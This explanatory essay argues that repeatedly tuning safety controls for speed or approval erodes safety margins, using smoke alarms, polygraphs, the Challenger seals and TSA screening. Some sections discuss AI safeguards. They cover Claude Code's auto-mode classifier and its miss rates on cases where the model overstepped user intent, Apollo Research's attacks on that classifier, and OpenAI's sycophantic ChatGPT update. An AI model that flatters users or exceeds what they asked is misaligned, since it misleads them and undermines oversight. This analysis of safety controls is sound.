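# How tuning safety controls to throughput or approval erodes safety margins

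## What does it mean to tune a safety control to throughput or approval?

A safety control is any check that can stop or change an action to prevent harm. Examples include smoke alarms, airport X-ray machines, the tests a product must pass before release, and the filter that blocks an AI model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Organisations usually adjust these checks after installing them, often because the checks hold up work or irritate the people who live with them. Many of these adjustments are improvements. The worry is that a long series of adjustments, each sensible at the time, can leave much less protection than anyone intended. Researchers have studied this pattern in spaceflight, aviation and medicine. AI companies now run the same kind of controls on the requests their models receive and the actions their models take.

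### A rule with a threshold

Most controls measure something, compare it with a threshold, and act on the result. The threshold is the score or level of evidence at which the control blocks, flags or passes a case. A smoke alarm, for example, measures particles in the air and sounds above a certain density. If burning toast sets it off, that is a false positive, a harmless case that the control blocks or flags. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful case that the control lets through.

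False positives are by far the more familiar error. A contractor visited about a thousand American homes for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024). Among households with smoke alarms, 42 per cent reported that an alarm had sounded without a fire in the past twelve months, and three-quarters of those households blamed cooking. Only 3 per cent of households had had an accidental fire.

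A control that raises many false alarms may still be well adjusted. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) calculates when the body's own alarms, such as panic and pain, should go off. If a response gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds the loss from responding divided by the loss from not responding to a real danger. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile once the chance of a lion exceeds 1 in 100. At that threshold, 99 in 100 flights are false alarms, and the rule is still correct. A large number of false positives is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that somebody should loosen a control.

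How much changing the threshold can help depends on how well the control separates the two kinds of case. Suppose an alarm gives every event a smoke score. Scores from cooking follow a bell curve centred on 0, and scores from fires follow an equally wide curve centred on 2, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). If the alarm sounds when a score exceeds a threshold *t*, the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(*t*) and the miss rate is Φ(*t* − 2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The last column of the table gives the misses of a better sensor, whose fire scores centre on 3. The numbers are invented for illustration.

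| Threshold | False positives | Misses, ordinary sensor | Misses, better sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 16% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of fires caught against the share of harmless events that set off the alarm, with one point for each threshold. It shows every pair of error rates that a given control can reach. Making the ordinary sensor less sensitive only moves it along its curve, so it gives fewer false alarms but misses more fires. The better sensor has a different curve, on which both error rates can be lower than the ordinary sensor's.

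The same logic applies to any imperfect test. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) applies it to lie-detector screening of staff in American security agencies and adds a third factor, the base rate, which is how common the harmful cases are. Suppose 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators, and the test is more accurate than the council's committee thought polygraphs could be in practice. A threshold strict enough to catch 16 of the 20 would also flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 innocent employees. An agency can avoid most of these false alarms by choosing what the committee called a "friendly" threshold, under which hardly anyone fails, but the test will then miss most spies. The committee allowed that such a test might still deter some.

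### What there is to tune

Moving the threshold is the obvious adjustment, and it is often hard to distinguish from a real improvement. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs commands on the user's computer and originally asked permission before most of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing the user's approval with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block". Its first stage is quick and errs towards blocking, and its second reasons more carefully about only the actions the first has flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. In 52 real cases where the model had overstepped what the user wanted, it raised the share of these the classifier missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

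The change seems to have made the control both better and looser. Under the bell-curve model used in the table, adding the second stage increases the distance between harmless and harmful cases from about 2.9 to about 3.6, so the full system separates them better. Results on a separate set of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data also suggest this. But Anthropic used the whole improvement to reduce interruptions, and gave up some protection to reduce them further. The company openly acknowledged this, calling the result a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission prompts altogether and "arguably a regression" for those who had been reading every prompt carefully. Whether a change reduces safety therefore depends on what it replaces.

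An organisation can also keep the threshold the same but reduce what the control covers, through standing exemptions for some users, traffic or actions. Claude Code users write such exemptions themselves, as rules that always allow a certain type of command. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created at least one such rule for shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on. Moving a control can also change what it covers. One participant in *Renegotiating autonomy and safety*, a study of older adults living with monitoring systems, found the smoke alarm too sensitive to cooking and moved it elsewhere.

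Moving an alarm can be good practice. The American fire code calls for at least ten feet between an alarm and a cooker, and CPSC found that about half of the alarms nearest the kitchen were closer than that. Exemptions are harder to track because error rates normally cover only the cases that reach a control. An exemption can therefore leave both error rates unchanged while harmful cases bypass the control.

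The least visible thing to tune is the evidence standard, which is the kind and amount of evidence people require before they accept that something is safe, including the control itself. Relying on a household's belief that its smoke alarms work takes less effort than testing them, but it can miss faults. Most households in the CPSC survey believed that all their smoke alarms worked, but when interviewers tested alarms in those homes, 16 per cent of the households had at least one with a fault.

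Redefining success can make a safety control look more accurate without changing how it works. The National Research Council committee heard that 85 of the first 2,000 people tested in the US Department of Energy's polygraph programme showed a significant response, admitted to a minor lapse and were then cleared by the department. If the test was meant to find serious breaches, as officials told the committee, those were 85 false positives. Some in the programme counted them as successes and called the test highly accurate. On that wider definition, every employee with a minor lapse who passed should have counted as a miss, yet the examiners seemed to score those people as correctly cleared.

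The sample size a company requires is also part of its standard of evidence. Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate comes from 52 cases, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. A company that accepted that figure as proof that the miss rate was below 20 per cent would be using a weaker standard than one that waited for 500 cases. In high-hazard industries, and lately in AI, much of this evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

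### Throughput, and two meanings of approval

A throughput metric, such as queue length, review time or the number of releases a year, measures how much work passes a control in a given time. For example, Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes). The control may not have caused all of that increase, because the people who adopted it may already have been busier programmers.

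Organisations have good reasons to watch such numbers, because delay costs money and false positives do harm. In the polygraph example, loyal employees may lose their careers, and the agencies lose skilled people and spend investigators' time on the innocent. The National Research Council committee counted this as damage to national security too, since screening that drives out essential staff weakens the security it is meant to protect.

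False positives can also make a control useless by leading people to ignore or disable it. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* describes a large programme that installed smoke alarms in informal settlements in Cape Town. Nuisance alarms grew more frequent, people gradually stopped reacting, and many households took the devices down. Ahrens (2019), in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, found that when an alarm failed in a fire large enough to trigger it, the battery was missing or disconnected in 43 per cent of cases, and she noted that people often disable alarms because of unwanted soundings. The CPSC survey gives weaker support for this link. Of the twelve households that had disconnected an alarm, four blamed nuisance soundings and five said that the alarm no longer worked. Still, the risk of dying in a reported home fire is 54 per cent lower with a working alarm than without one,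 so a looser setting can sometimes be safer if it keeps people from disabling the alarm.

"Approval" has two meanings that are easily confused. One is the approval rate, the share of cases that a control or a reviewer lets through. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and later reported 97 per cent. Alone, such a figure is almost uninformative, because it could mean that nearly every command is harmless or that nobody reads the prompts. Telling which is true requires cases whose right answer is known beforehand. In a test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6 per cent of them refused it. However, Anthropic sells the automatic alternative, and the testers were working on somebody else's code, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work.

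Approval feedback means ratings by users or reviewers that a developer uses to train or select a system. These ratings shape the system itself rather than decide whether a particular case may pass. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the reward signals in training, the scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. OpenAI later judged that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Approval also influenced the release decision. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and the company launched it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

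### Margin, erosion and the claim

A safety margin is the distance between where a system operates and where harm becomes likely. For a filter, it is the band of probably harmless cases that the filter blocks as a precaution. The band is useful because the filter can't perfectly separate harmless cases from harmful ones, and a filter that separates them better can use a narrower band. Smoke alarms are again the clearest example. Ahrens reports that UL, a product-testing body, planned to require that, from 2020, new alarms resist cooking smoke and still respond to burning polyurethane foam within three minutes. An alarm that passes both tests gives fewer false alarms, and the foam test is meant to catch any loss of protection that comes with that reduction.

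Erosion is a gradual loss of safety margin through steps that each looked reasonable at the time. The theory of drift addresses why such steps should add up in one direction when nobody intends it, but the claim to be tested can be stated without that theory. When an organisation repeatedly adjusts a safety control to raise throughput or approval, without holding misses to a fixed limit, the share of harmful cases that get past the control, including exempted ones, tends to be higher after the adjustments than before them, even though each adjustment looked reasonable at the time.

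The clearest evidence against the claim that this tuning erodes safety margins would be controls that became faster or better liked over many adjustments while their miss rates on comparable harmful cases stayed level or fell. Anthropic's auto mode, which is meant to interrupt people less, may be one example. After the safety firm Apollo Research attacked it and Anthropic strengthened it in response, its classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic says it did this mainly by giving the classifier more information, which would mean a better trade-off between misses and false positives. But it published no false-positive rate for the strengthened version, so a stricter threshold could account for some of the gain.

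The claim would also fail if organisations tightened their controls about as often and as far as they loosened them, or if the extra cases a loosened filter lets through contained almost nothing harmful. Some losses of protection are not erosion. For example, a company that measures, publishes and accepts the extra misses has openly made a trade-off, though perhaps a bad one.

Accidents are a poor guide to which of these is true, because investigators review a control's history after a disaster, but nobody writes a report on the organisation that loosened the same kind of check and came to no harm. A clean record also proves little. Based on the CPSC figures, a household that unplugs its smoke alarm has about a 97 per cent chance of getting through the next year without a fire.

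## Why does the margin shrink when nobody decides to shrink it?

The people who run a control are more likely to hear about its false alarms than its misses. When a filter blocks a harmless request, the user notices at once and may well complain. When it passes a harmful one, often only the sender knows. Similarly, an innocent employee who fails a lie-detector test will protest, but a spy who passes has every reason to keep quiet.

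The filter's own log is little help in finding misses, because a harmful case that got through looks the same there as a harmless one. Any damage may appear months later and somewhere else, and tracing it to the filter takes an investigation that nobody yet has a reason to open. False positives are much easier to count. When harmful cases are rare, almost every block is a false positive, so the number of blocks is a close estimate.

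When a team loosens a safety threshold, complaints tend to fall and the queue tends to shorten quickly, usually with no incident afterward. The team reasonably concludes that the old setting was too strict. The new setting becomes normal, and the team judges the next proposed change against it. The margin can shrink this way for years without anyone being careless or caring less about safety than before.

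### Four quiet periods

This example uses invented numbers. A filter receives 1,000,000 harmless cases and 100 harmful ones in each period. Harmless scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and harmful scores follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold, so raising the threshold loosens the filter. The company starts with a threshold of 1.5 and raises it three times. One miss in 100 becomes visible, meaning that somebody discovers the harm and traces it to the filter.

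| Period | Threshold | Harmless cases blocked | Harmful cases missed | Chance of no visible incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 66,800 | 7 | 94% |
| 2 | 2 | 22,750 | 16 | 85% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6,200 | 31 | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 1,350 | 50 | 61% |

The last column is based on how many misses we should expect to come to light. In the fourth period there are 50 misses, each with a 1-in-100 chance of coming to light, so the expected number is 0.5 and the probability that none does is about e^−0.5, or 61 per cent. Over all four periods the filter misses slightly more than 100 harmful cases, of which about 1.03 should come to light, so the chance of no visible incident is about e^−1.03, or 36 per cent. More than a third of companies that did this would see the number of blocked users fall by 98 per cent and see no incident, even though the number of harmful cases getting through had risen more than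 sevenfold.

Each step also spares fewer harmless cases than the one before for every extra harmful case let through. The ratio is about 4,800 to 1 when the threshold moves from 1.5 to 2, about 1,100 to 1 from 2 to 2.5, and only about 250 to 1 from 2.5 to 3. Depending on how bad the harm is, the company might be right to take the first step and badly wrong to take the last, but its incident record will probably look the same after both.

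Undercounting misses could produce this entire movement, even if the company's values never changed. Suppose the company considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false positive. If a false positive costs 1, the total cost in a period is

1,000,000 × [1 − Φ(*t*)] + 10,000 × 100 × Φ(*t* − 3),

where *t* is the threshold and Φ is the bell-curve function from the smoke-alarm example. This cost is lowest at *t* = 1.5, the strictest setting in the table. But if the company counts only the misses it discovers, the second term becomes 100 times smaller, and the apparent cost is lowest at *t* = 1.5 + ln(100)/3, which is just over 3.

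In general, if a company discovers a share *v* of its misses and a share *w* of its false positives, the threshold that looks best to it is too loose by ln(*w*/*v*)/*d*, where *d* is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The bias disappears if the company discovers the same share of both kinds of error, and the threshold becomes too strict if it discovers a larger share of its misses. The bias is also smaller for a better filter, which has a larger *d*.

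When incidents surface, they create pressure to restore the margin, sometimes strong pressure. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update within days. When harms are rare, though, the correction tends to come late. A company that starts with a filter threshold of 1.5 and raises it by 0.5 after every period without an incident has about a 59 per cent chance of reaching 3 before it sees its first incident.

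### What a clean record proves

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for interpreting a record with no incidents, called the rule of three. Suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same unknown probability *p* of producing an incident. The probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

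(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 trials without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

The filter's four quiet periods contained 400 harmful cases, so by the rule, up to 3 in 400 such cases could lead to a visible incident. Since only one miss in 100 becomes visible, the filter could be missing about 300 in 400, or 75 per cent. Three quiet periods would barely rule out a filter that missed everything. To show that the miss rate was no higher than the original 7 per cent, the company would need about 45 quiet periods, which would take more than eleven years if each lasted three months.

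Even this is generous, because the rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the rate stays the same. One attacker might be behind most of a period's harmful cases, which would leave the company with far fewer than 100 independent trials. The miss rate also changes as the company loosens the filter. The first three periods tested stricter settings than the one now in use, so only the fourth provides direct evidence about a threshold of 3, and that period had a 61 per cent chance of being quiet anyway.

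A year without incidents is still modest evidence that the company hasn't loosened the threshold. A company that left it at 1.5 throughout would have a 77 per cent chance of four quiet periods, compared with 36 per cent for the company that loosened it. An outsider who first thought the two histories equally likely should therefore lower the probability of loosening from 50 per cent to about 32 per cent.

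An organisation that reads too much into its safety record can end up trusting a safety case that no longer describes its system. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives a hypothetical runway example. To get more aircraft through in clear, dry weather, the operators let the automated controls stay engaged for longer or allow an aircraft to stray further from its intended track. Either change breaks a requirement that the safety case set before the system went into service. But traffic moves faster and nothing bad happens, so nobody sees the change as a violation. Several protections can loosen this way, and each incident-free month makes the added risk harder to see. The paper calls this practical drift, and stresses that the operators are making an ordinary trade-off and do not intend to undermine safety.

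### Pressure, learning and what counts as normal

The biased feedback explains why a threshold can move with little opposition. Safety researchers have offered several accounts of what moves it, most of them written before anyone was filtering requests to AI models.

The best-known explanation is by Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes work as taking place within three boundaries. The organisation fails financially if it crosses the first, the workload becomes unacceptable past the second, and the organisation can no longer do the work safely past the third. Within these limits, people have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower cost and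 staff look for ways to save effort, so the variations that survive tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. A safety campaign counters this pressure only while someone keeps it going.

Adding more layers of protection doesn't necessarily solve this. In a system with several defences, breaking one has no immediate visible effect because the others still hold. Rasmussen concludes that such defences are likely to degenerate over time when pressure to cut costs dominates. Suppose two teams each run an independent check that misses 10 per cent of harmful cases, so that 1 per cent get past both. Each team then relaxes its check until it misses 30 per cent, believing that the other team's check still misses only 10. Both teams expect 3 per cent of harmful cases to get through, but 9 per cent do.

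Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. At different times, people in different departments had made decisions about passenger numbers, lorry loads, schedules and docking. Each was trying to run their own part efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined. His remark that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel" also applies to the imaginary filter, whose owners learn of every block but only one miss in 100.

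Rasmussen is also sceptical of just making the margin bigger, because people adapt to safety improvements by using them to perform better. He gives anti-lock brakes as an example. Anthropic did something similar, though knowingly and in public, when it used a better classifier to interrupt programmers less often. Rasmussen even suggests that working close to a boundary everyone can see may be safer than demanding a large margin that then wears away unpredictably. *Going Solid*, a paper applying his model to patient safety, calls the model descriptive rather than normative. The model claims that operations tend to move in a certain direction, and that claim needs to be checked against what they actually do.

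Starbuck and Milliken (1988) put more weight on what people learn from experience. In *Challenger: fine-tuning the odds until something breaks*, about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle, they argue that past successes and gradual acclimatisation change what decision-makers believe about the chance of future success. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly inconsistent goals, and fine-tuning results when both groups pursue those goals while trying to learn from experience. Each adjustment lowers the probability of success, and the process continues until there is a serious failure.

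Under cost pressure alone, as in Rasmussen's picture, people might know they were taking more risk and feel uneasy about it. If Starbuck and Milliken are right, people also come to believe they have less to worry about after quiet periods, even though those periods prove little. The company with the imaginary filter would be most confident in the fourth period, when it was missing half of all harmful cases.

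The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that experience changes what people count as a warning. Her *System Effects* compares the Challenger disaster with the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, 17 years later. Before each accident, engineers had repeatedly seen a part behave in a way its design did not allow for, and each time had judged it safe to fly. She calls this the normalization of deviance. In her account, NASA's staff were convinced that they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules, so the term does not mean that people knowingly broke them.

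She identifies three patterns that made the warnings easy to misread. Some signals were mixed: a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others became routine, and their recurrence came to look like a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each safe return then strengthened the belief that the problem was tolerable. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger, but by the rule of three, that record is still consistent with a loss rate as high as about one flight in eight.

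Vaughan gives cost and schedule an important role, but a narrower one than Rasmussen does. NASA always halted flights for problems that clearly threatened to destroy the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it never thoroughly analysed the ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to be surviving. Reviewers did not correct this because they depended on the project teams for information. The internal safety office depended on the organisation it oversaw for money and authority, while an independent panel inspected too rarely. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The way the work was organised kept the seriousness of both problems from the people responsible for oversight, even though people throughout the agency knew about the problems and nobody was hiding anything.

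Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, offers a more everyday explanation, which he calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People rarely have the time or information to be as thorough as the rules require, so they take shortcuts. They skip a check because the thing looks fine, or because someone else has checked it or will check it later. These shortcuts usually work, and Hollnagel emphasises that the same habits explain both why work normally goes well and why it sometimes goes badly. The trade-off leads to drift only if something makes the shortcuts accumulate. A reviewer who cuts corners on a busy Monday could be careful again on Tuesday, unless, for example, management has come to expect Monday's pace.

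These theories make different predictions, though they are often presented as one idea. Suppose a company removed all pressure for speed from the team that runs its filter. If Rasmussen is right about what drives the loosening, it should slow down, and Hollnagel's hurried reviewers should become more thorough. On Vaughan's account, the team would probably leave the threshold where it was, because by then they would see it as the correct setting. If Starbuck and Milliken are right, confidence would keep growing as long as nothing went wrong. Showing people the true miss rate should help in every case, though Vaughan's account suggests they might explain it away.

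### Is drift just a name for change that ended badly?

These theories have a serious weakness: researchers built them largely by studying accidents. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, on drift in healthcare, calls it "a seemingly universal truth" that early warning signals turn up in the aftermath of major accidents. But if people looked as hard at hospitals that had no major accident, they might find just as many near misses, broken machines and skipped procedures, in which case these signals would not predict accidents.

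Rasmussen provides a good argument for this objection. He points out that people never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke one. He meant this as a warning against blaming individuals, but it also applies to drift, because working practices are always changing and it is just as easy to find a series of changes that led up to the accident. His evidence that organisations migrate towards accidents comes from court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, all of which were disasters.

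The theory is also hard to refute. An accident is taken as evidence that the organisation drifted over the boundary, but the absence of one doesn't count against the theory, because the organisation may not have reached the boundary yet. Nobody can say in advance where the boundary is or how fast the organisation is approaching it. The claim that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure is not much easier to test, since it sets no date by which the failure should have happened. Sidney Dekker, one of the main writers on the subject, accepts part of this criticism. In *Why we need new accident models*, he considers drift into failure a large part of the remaining risk in aerospace, but says it is hard to model, and so to understand and predict, with the usual approaches.

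Safety margins do not always shrink. Rasmussen notes that companies had already reached a high level of industrial safety, and describes how designers make aircraft, trains and hotels safer by studying the latest major accident. This would be hard to explain if cost pressure always weakened defences.

Defenders of the idea of drift have a good reply to this objection, which is that people can tell whether protection has declined even if nobody can predict when an accident will happen. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the lessons of the engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. Leveson holds that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk, and that this migration is predictable. She says organisations can prevent it through design or detect it during operation with leading indicators, measurements that change before an accident. In the worked example, the filter misses half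 of all harmful cases in the fourth period whether or not anybody is hurt, and the company could find this out by running a few hundred known harmful cases through it.

If one-sided feedback causes the drift, controls against frequent and quickly visible harms should hold steady or improve, while controls against rare or delayed harms should loosen under the same pressure for speed unless somebody measures their misses. Rasmussen distinguishes frequent, small accidents at work, where a company can measure its safety directly from the number of injuries, from events like a nuclear meltdown, which are so rare that past accidents cannot guide the design. The explanation would be wrong if both kinds of control loosened equally, or if neither did. If it is right, it would also explain why industries that investigate their accidents thoroughly can become safer.

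This reply makes the theory testable but does not confirm it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* is the most direct attempt to formalise Rasmussen's model. It simulates an organisation using system dynamics, a method that represents the organisation as quantities that influence one another through feedback and calculates how they change over time. The simulated organisation drifts towards the boundary and ends up "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of a catastrophic failure, as Rasmussen said it would. This shows that the theory is coherent enough to simulate. But the modellers built the simulation from Rasmussen's description, so the result is not independent evidence that real organisations behave this way.

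*Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009) presents another simulation, which combines theories of how organisations learn from mistakes with psychological research on safety climate. That research has identified organisational factors that predict safety across different organisations, which suggests that such factors can be seen before an accident. But a factor that distinguishes safer companies from less safe ones doesn't show that any one company is getting worse.

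*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure drift by using software's change history to quantify what it calls the observable part of Rasmussen's model. With these records, the researchers could distinguish a system that had moved relative to its limits from one whose limits somebody had revised. This distinction matters for safety controls because a filter can appear well within its limits only because the company has relaxed them.

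In a separate experiment, the researchers used a statistical control chart that combines several measurements, weights recent ones more heavily and raises an alarm when the measurements shift. Whether the chart detected a change depended on how they chose to represent the system, so two teams watching the same software could disagree about whether it was drifting. The researchers leave it to further studies to test whether knowing a system's trajectory leads to better decisions. Those studies would use boundaries based on the service the software actually provides.

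## What happened when older industries tuned safety checks to speed?

Records from the space shuttle programme, American airport screening, American drug review and Uber's self-driving cars show how safety controls gave way to speed or convenience. Accident investigators examined two of these cases after people died. In the other two, auditors or researchers measured how well the control worked without waiting for a disaster.

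### The shuttle's booster seals

Each shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which workers assembled from segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against the burning gas. The safety control was the flight readiness review, a series of meetings at successively higher levels of NASA that had to clear every launch. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original limit on acceptable damage was zero. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how that limit changed.

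After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. The review for the next flight did not mention it. By the end of 1982, tests had convinced managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme, that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint open. They reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a failure, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Two officials told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this.

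After a flight in February 1984 came back with damage in two joints, NASA began to work with an explicit limit. Thiokol had calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. With that margin of 5 to 6 per cent, NASA accepted that some damage would occur. Then, in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal, but this one never did. The backup ring held, although the gas damaged it too.

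Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which required it to resolve the problem or justify flying anyway before each launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters there, waived the constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger. He agreed with a commission member that NASA had tolerated damage beyond the predicted maximum on the grounds that some margin was left. He also called the margin wide, since a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing and the worst damage in a joint between segments was 0.053 inches. That is a factor of more than two, but the flight reviews had relied on the much narrower gap between 0.090 and 0.095 inches.

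Pressure to clear work also affected the system that tracked unsolved problems. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, requested closure of the O-ring problem while his team was still looking for a fix. Asked why, he told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, an entry in the tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but it kept the constraint from coming up in Challenger's review.

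NASA did make one check stricter, and this seems to have made the damage more common. Before a flight, technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the space between the two rings. At low pressure, the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. Raising the pressure solved this but blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage or leaking gas there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Witnesses from both organisations said they had known about the connection, but NASA accepted the result.

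The 24 safe flights before Challenger were consistent with a loss rate as high as about 12 per cent, and even that figure wrongly assumes the flights were alike. The commission found damaged rings on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The four safe cold flights were consistent with a loss rate as high as 53 per cent, and the joint temperature at Challenger's launch was 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

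Thiokol's engineers argued against launching because of the cold, but the managers who discussed it the night before looked only at flights with damage. Those flights had launched at 53 to 75 degrees, and the damage showed no obvious relation to temperature. The link between cold and damage appears only when the undamaged flights are included.

People still disagree about why this happened. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the people who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the seals, and would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the more serious charge that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and failed to tell senior officials. In Diane Vaughan's account, repeated safe flights had made the damage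 seem normal, which implies that better communication might not have been enough.

The record gives some support to each side. Information was getting lost on its way up, and some people who had it still thought the risk acceptable. An 18-page analysis that discussed cold weather had become a single chart that didn't mention temperature by the time it reached the top level of review. But in August 1985, a briefing gave headquarters a history of the damage that the commission thought detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, and the same briefing advised that it was safe to continue flying.

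### Airport queues and missed weapons

In *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration* (Roering, 2015), Becky Roering, a manager at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in Minnesota, said that wait times were the first item on the agency's daily dashboard. The TSA screens passengers at American airports, and an excessive wait required an immediate report, an analysis and corrective action. Monthly tests of whether officers could find weapons and explosives did not count towards any performance measure. Officers who missed a test item got some basic retraining, but many officers might never face a covert test.

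Roering was in a bitter dispute with the agency and had reported it to investigators, so she was not a neutral witness. But TSA's new head, Peter Neffenger, gave Congress much the same explanation a few months later. In *Statement of Peter Neffenger* (Neffenger, 2015), he blamed measures that emphasised shorter waits and described pressure to clear passengers quickly "at the risk of not diligently resolving alarms". He also blamed growing passenger numbers, more hand luggage, complicated procedures and officers' poor training in the limits of their equipment.

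TSA had meanwhile let more people avoid full screening through PreCheck, a programme that gave low-risk travellers a faster, lighter check. John Roth, the Inspector General of the department that oversees TSA, described four ways the programme had grown since 2012, until it covered nearly half of all flyers (Roth, 2015). TSA admitted groups that the government had already vetted or knew well, and expanded a scheme in which individuals applied for vetting. It also wrote rules that treated broad categories of passengers as low-risk. Finally, under a practice called managed inclusion, it sent members of the general public to the fast lanes without having assessed them.

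The evidence that these passengers were safe became weaker as the programme expanded. Unlike vetting an applicant, picking somebody at random from a queue provides no information about that person. Roering said that fewer people had enrolled than TSA expected, so the agency kept widening the rules to move more passengers through. One form of managed inclusion used sniffer dogs, which had found the explosives in every test she had watched. The other combined explosives checks with officers who looked for suspicious behaviour, and she knew of no test designed to measure how well that worked.

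Roth testified in *TSA* (2015) that these extra checks were often missing. He also described covert tests at eight airports by auditors with no special training, and called the results "disappointing and troubling". The official figures are secret, but Government Executive's *TSA Chief Notes Progress After January's Passenger Screening Debacle* (2015) gave the leaked result as 95 per cent of prohibited items missed, and other press reports gave it as 67 failures in 70 tests. If the second figure is right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate is about 88 to 99 per cent. TSA could also cite the more than 2,200 firearms its officers had found in a year, but that count does not show how many guns they missed.

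Neffenger told Congress that the auditors had tested only one part of aviation security and that the whole system was still effective. Roth had already said, in testimony for the same hearing, that the tests covered the whole checkpoint under real conditions and that nobody should play them down. Neffenger has a point, because checkpoint tests don't measure how well watch lists or air marshals work. But those are little help against an attacker whom no agency has identified, and Roth noted that 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001 were unknown to the intelligence services.

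The tests are good evidence that screening was poor, but weaker evidence that it had got worse, because no comparable earlier miss rate is public. Roth's office had already found serious weaknesses in body scanners in 2011, in access to secure areas in 2012 and in baggage screening in 2014. The 2014 review concluded that baggage screening had not improved since 2009 despite more than $550 million of investment. A preoccupation with queues may have reduced protection at the checkpoints, or it may have kept people from noticing that protection had always been low. The growth of the exemptions is better documented than any fall in detection.

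TSA tightened its controls after the results came out. It retrained officers, ran more tests, added measures of security to its managers' scorecards, and in September 2015 ended the form of managed inclusion that used behaviour officers. No attack had forced these changes, so they are a counterexample to the idea that organisations loosen controls until there is a catastrophe. An independent office had measured the misses, and The Washington Times (2015) reported that the disclosure led to the removal of TSA's acting director.

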